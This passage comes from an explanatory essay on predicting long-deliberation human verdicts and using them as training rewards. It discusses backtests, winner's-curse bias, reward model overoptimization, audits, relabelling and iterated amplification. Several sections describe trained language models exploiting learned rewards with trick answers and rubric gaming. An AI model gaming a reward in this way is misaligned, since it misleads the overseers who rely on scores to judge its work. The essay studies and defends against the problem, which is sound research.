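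If the model needs at least two budgets to learn how judgments change, five budgets allow three one-step tests, which predict the verdicts at 16, 64 and 256 minutes, but only one three-step test. The longest jumps therefore get the least testing, although they most resemble the one the developer wants to make. The test also takes a lot of judging time, about 1,700 hours for 256-minute verdicts on 400 summaries.

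Passing a backtest shows that the model learned something about how these judgments change, and that the pattern held up to 256 minutes. A developer could reasonably rely on it to predict judgments of similar summaries made with that much deliberation, or perhaps a little more. But a year is more than five fourfold steps away, and the backtest can't detect a change in the pattern anywhere in that range. Failing is more informative, because a model that can't extrapolate from 64 minutes to 256 is unlikely to extrapolate from 256 minutes to a year.

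### Choosing the highest prediction

So far, the predictor has only forecast verdicts on existing summaries. In training, its forecasts become the reward for a language model, which learns to write whatever gets the highest predicted verdict. This favours good answers, but also answers that the predictor overrates.

Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the predictor's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer with the highest predicted verdict will look about 0.32 better than it is, because the largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations. With ten answers the exaggeration is 0.15, and with a million it is 0.49. A test on random answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average error over all the answers is close to zero.

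If the answers also differ in quality, choosing the highest prediction still helps. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for quality as well, the best-looking of 1,000 answers appears to be 0.46 better than average and is really 0.23 better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the exaggeration when someone picks the best of K candidates by a noisy measurement:

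(1 − h²) σ κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula also applies to choosing a predictor by its backtest. If a developer tests 20 models whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and half the variance is noise, the winner will look about 1.9 points better than it is. That is nearly all of the model's two-point lead in the table. Testing the winner again on fresh cases gives an unbiased score.

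Independent errors like these make the gain look bigger than it is, but they don't turn it into a loss. Optimization makes answers worse when the largest errors are in the answers it selects. Suppose one answer in a thousand uses a trick that gets it the highest predicted verdict but makes it worthless. Choosing the answer with the highest predicted verdict will select a trick answer about 1 percent of the time from a set of ten, and about 63 percent of the time from a set of 1,000. A backtest on 400 random answers would probably include no trick answers.

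A study of refugee resettlement shows that a good test score can be misleading. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that uses a statistical model to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no way of matching could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation method, which uses a model to estimate the outcomes of the new matches, still showed employment gains of about 60 percent, within the 22 to 75 percent range of published estimates for real programs.

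Bastani and colleagues showed that this problem can persist despite the usual safeguards of accuracy on held-out data, random past assignments, and evaluation by a separately trained model. The held-out data contain the matches that officials used to make, but the optimizer chooses different ones, and the model may be systematically wrong about those. A more reliable method is to evaluate the new program using only refugees whose random assignment happened to agree with its choice. For predicted verdicts, the equivalent is to collect slow judgments of the answers that the trained system produces.

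### Evidence from learned rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that as a language model trains harder against a learned reward, its answers improve, then stop improving and often get worse, while the predicted reward keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this pattern recurs across training methods and also appears when a system simply picks the best-scoring of many answers.

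Two recent experiments compared scores from a cheap judge with scores from a more careful one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions while a cheap language model scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much scored a separate set of answers. In the main medical run, scores from the stronger judge peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the cheap judge climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, scores from the stronger judge fell 22 points from their peak.

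Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without making one curve fall as the other rose. They reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same criterion every time. On science questions, the decline shrank from about 22 points to between 16 and 18.

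Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. With a weak judge in training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of this new credit early in medical training and 65 percent later. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. This suggests better judgments make a reward harder to exploit. But when judges compared answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. A week-long verdict could have the same weakness if the developer records only which boxes raters ticked on a checklist.

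Reward models improve slowly as training data grows. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the best true reward each could deliver before over-optimization set in. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. They compare the process to choosing among normally distributed draws using noisy comparisons, much like the example of the 1,000 answers. They recommend letting the trained model move away from the original only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

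In all these experiments, the "true" scores came from language models or larger reward models, so the results may not carry over exactly to people who deliberate for a week.

### Audits, abstention and fresh labels

A developer can keep checking the reward by collecting long judgments on a random fraction of cases, and can also use those judgments to correct the training signal, as described earlier. To detect over-optimization, the sample has to come from the answers the system currently favours. If the reward overrates those answers by 0.32, 25 yes-or-no verdicts would usually reveal it, because the standard error of their average is at most 0.10. At five hours each, they would take 125 hours. Rare faults are much harder to catch, since a sample of 25 has only a 22 percent chance of including a fault that affects one answer in a hundred.

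The model could also abstain when its prediction is unreliable. Ought wanted models that detect unfamiliar situations and then get guidance from a person or do something known to be safe. A developer could train several predictors and send a case to a human whenever their predictions disagree.

The closest recent evidence comes from a method that lowers scores instead of abstaining. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the predicted reward. They then had a language model generate as many as 512 answers to each grade-school maths problem and chose the one with the highest score. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79 percent with fewer answers and fell to 72 percent at 512. With the penalty,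 accuracy was 81 percent at 512.

On a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems, Yu and colleagues got only 1.7 percent right when they used the reward model alone to choose among 512 candidate answers. Adding the penalty raised this to 11 percent, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22 percent. So the penalty helps most where the reward model is worst, but it can also steer the system away from answers that are unusual because they are good.

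Disagreement among predictors is unlikely to reveal errors they all share, such as those learned from raters who trusted the same unreliable newspaper. It is also harder to interpret when predictors must use judgments made with up to five days of deliberation to predict the verdict after a year, because they have no data from budgets that long. They may disagree on almost every case because they make different assumptions about longer budgets, or agree only because they share an assumption.

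Stopping training early limits the damage but doesn't repair the reward. In the medical run, stopping at step 240 would have kept the best model, but the developer couldn't have identified that point from the training reward, which was still at or near its highest when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no new judgments. They showed the model the scoring criteria, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger panel's score did. The measure requires written criteria, so it wouldn't work directly for a reward that only predicts an overall verdict.

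Developers can at least partly repair the reward by pausing training, collecting new judgments of the current model's answers and retraining the predictor before continuing. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a large reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Keeping the data from every round worked much better than the alternatives. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had predicted diminishing returns. It makes the benefit proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four helps only twice as much as going from one to two. It also implies that fresh labels don't remove the over-optimization that comes from selecting random errors.

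Audits, fresh labels and most ways of deciding when to stop need slow judgments, so they work only for lengths of deliberation that people can complete. A five-day audit can show that an answer fails, but not that it would hold up after a year of deliberation.

### Stories and research plans

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the most useful recent test of stopping and relabelling. Ye and Benton studied two tasks that an expert can judge but no program can check. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project. Stronger Claude models stood in for the experts, writing a detailed critique of each story or plan before scoring it out of 100.

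Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton then tried to match this improvement with far fewer expert judgments. They used a weaker model as the grader and taught it to grade better with the expert's critiques. In one version, they put the critiques into a grading guide in the grader's prompt. They collected 100 expert judgments every 50 training steps, stopped training when the expert's scores fell, and rewrote the guide. In the other version, they retrained the grader on new critiques at regular intervals, without waiting for scores to fall.

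| How the cheap grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The percentages show how much of the improvement from direct expert training each method recovered. On research plans, rewriting the prompt gave no improvement over the untaught grader. Retraining worked much better, and the written critiques were essential to it. When the grader was trained only on the expert's scores, the story-writing model over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. This is a good reason to record people's reasoning along with their verdicts when collecting slow human judgments.

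Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert to judge, such as those where the expert and the cheap grader disagreed most, but this worked no better than choosing at random. They also found that over-optimization was hard to reverse, which is a reason to check for it often.

The relative savings are large, but the method still needs many judgments for human experts to make. The most efficient retraining setup for stories started with 3,000 expert judgments. At five hours each, these would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. The experiment covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and a language model may be a more consistent expert than a group of people. It also involves no extrapolation, since the researchers could collect the expert's verdict whenever they wanted.

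### Giving raters AI help

A developer could help people reach a verdict in the time they have that is similar to the one they would reach with more time, instead of extrapolating to it. Alice might spend five hours on a question with AI assistants that read sources and answer smaller questions for her, and reach a verdict that would otherwise have taken her a month. The developer trains a model to predict her assisted verdicts, uses that model as a better assistant in the next round, and repeats. This is *iterated amplification*, the larger plan behind Ought's experiment, and it also underlies Christiano's scheme for considered judgment.

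As in Christiano's scheme, people can produce every label, so the developer can run audits and backtests and doesn't need to assume a curve.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a training method that requires people to be able to do very small pieces of a task and divide larger pieces into smaller ones. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. OpenAI tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a program in place of the human. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on the correct answers.

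Evidence from realistic tasks is still limited. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites a 2021 book-summarization project as an early success. A model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, with feedback from people along the way. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the methods that nobody has evaluated on realistic tasks. The two papers may be using different standards, since a book divides naturally into passages, while in amplification people have to work out how to divide each new question.

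The evidence is better for the more basic claim that AI help can improve people's judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people and AI together answered questions better than either did alone, but notes other research in which the benefit depended heavily on the task. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, debates between AI systems help judges when the systems have information the judges lack, and help very little otherwise. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws on two more studies, in which the main limits were deciding which cases to give to people and designing good assistance.

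The main objection, as with considered judgment, is that some questions may not divide into parts that people can judge separately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls it an open question which tasks can be divided this way. In the network example, someone who considered the servers and the routers but not their interaction would miss an attack that needs both, however well the assistants handled each part. The assistants' mistakes can also carry over from one round to the next, because each round trains on verdicts that the previous round's model helped to produce.

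A developer can test whether the help works before relying on it. One group could judge a set of cases over five days without help, while another judges the same cases over five hours with it. If the assisted verdicts match the five-day ones, including where the five-day verdicts overturned people's first impressions, the help is a reasonable substitute for time on that kind of question. This would not test whether the help could also replace a year of thought.

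### A checklist for claimed predictions

Someone who hears that a model predicts people's idealized verdicts could ask:

1. Whose verdict does the model predict, after how long, and with what sources and help?
2. What is the longest budget at which anyone collected judgments, and how far beyond it is the target?
3. Did the developer hide every judgment at the largest budget, and did the model then beat the no-change forecast?
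4. How many of the flipped verdicts did it predict, and how many false alarms did it raise?
5. How well did it do two and three steps ahead?
6. How much does the forecast change under other assumptions that fit the same data?
7. Did people supply the slow verdicts, or did a stronger model stand in for them?
8. If a system has trained on the predictions, has anyone since collected slow judgments of a random sample of its answers?
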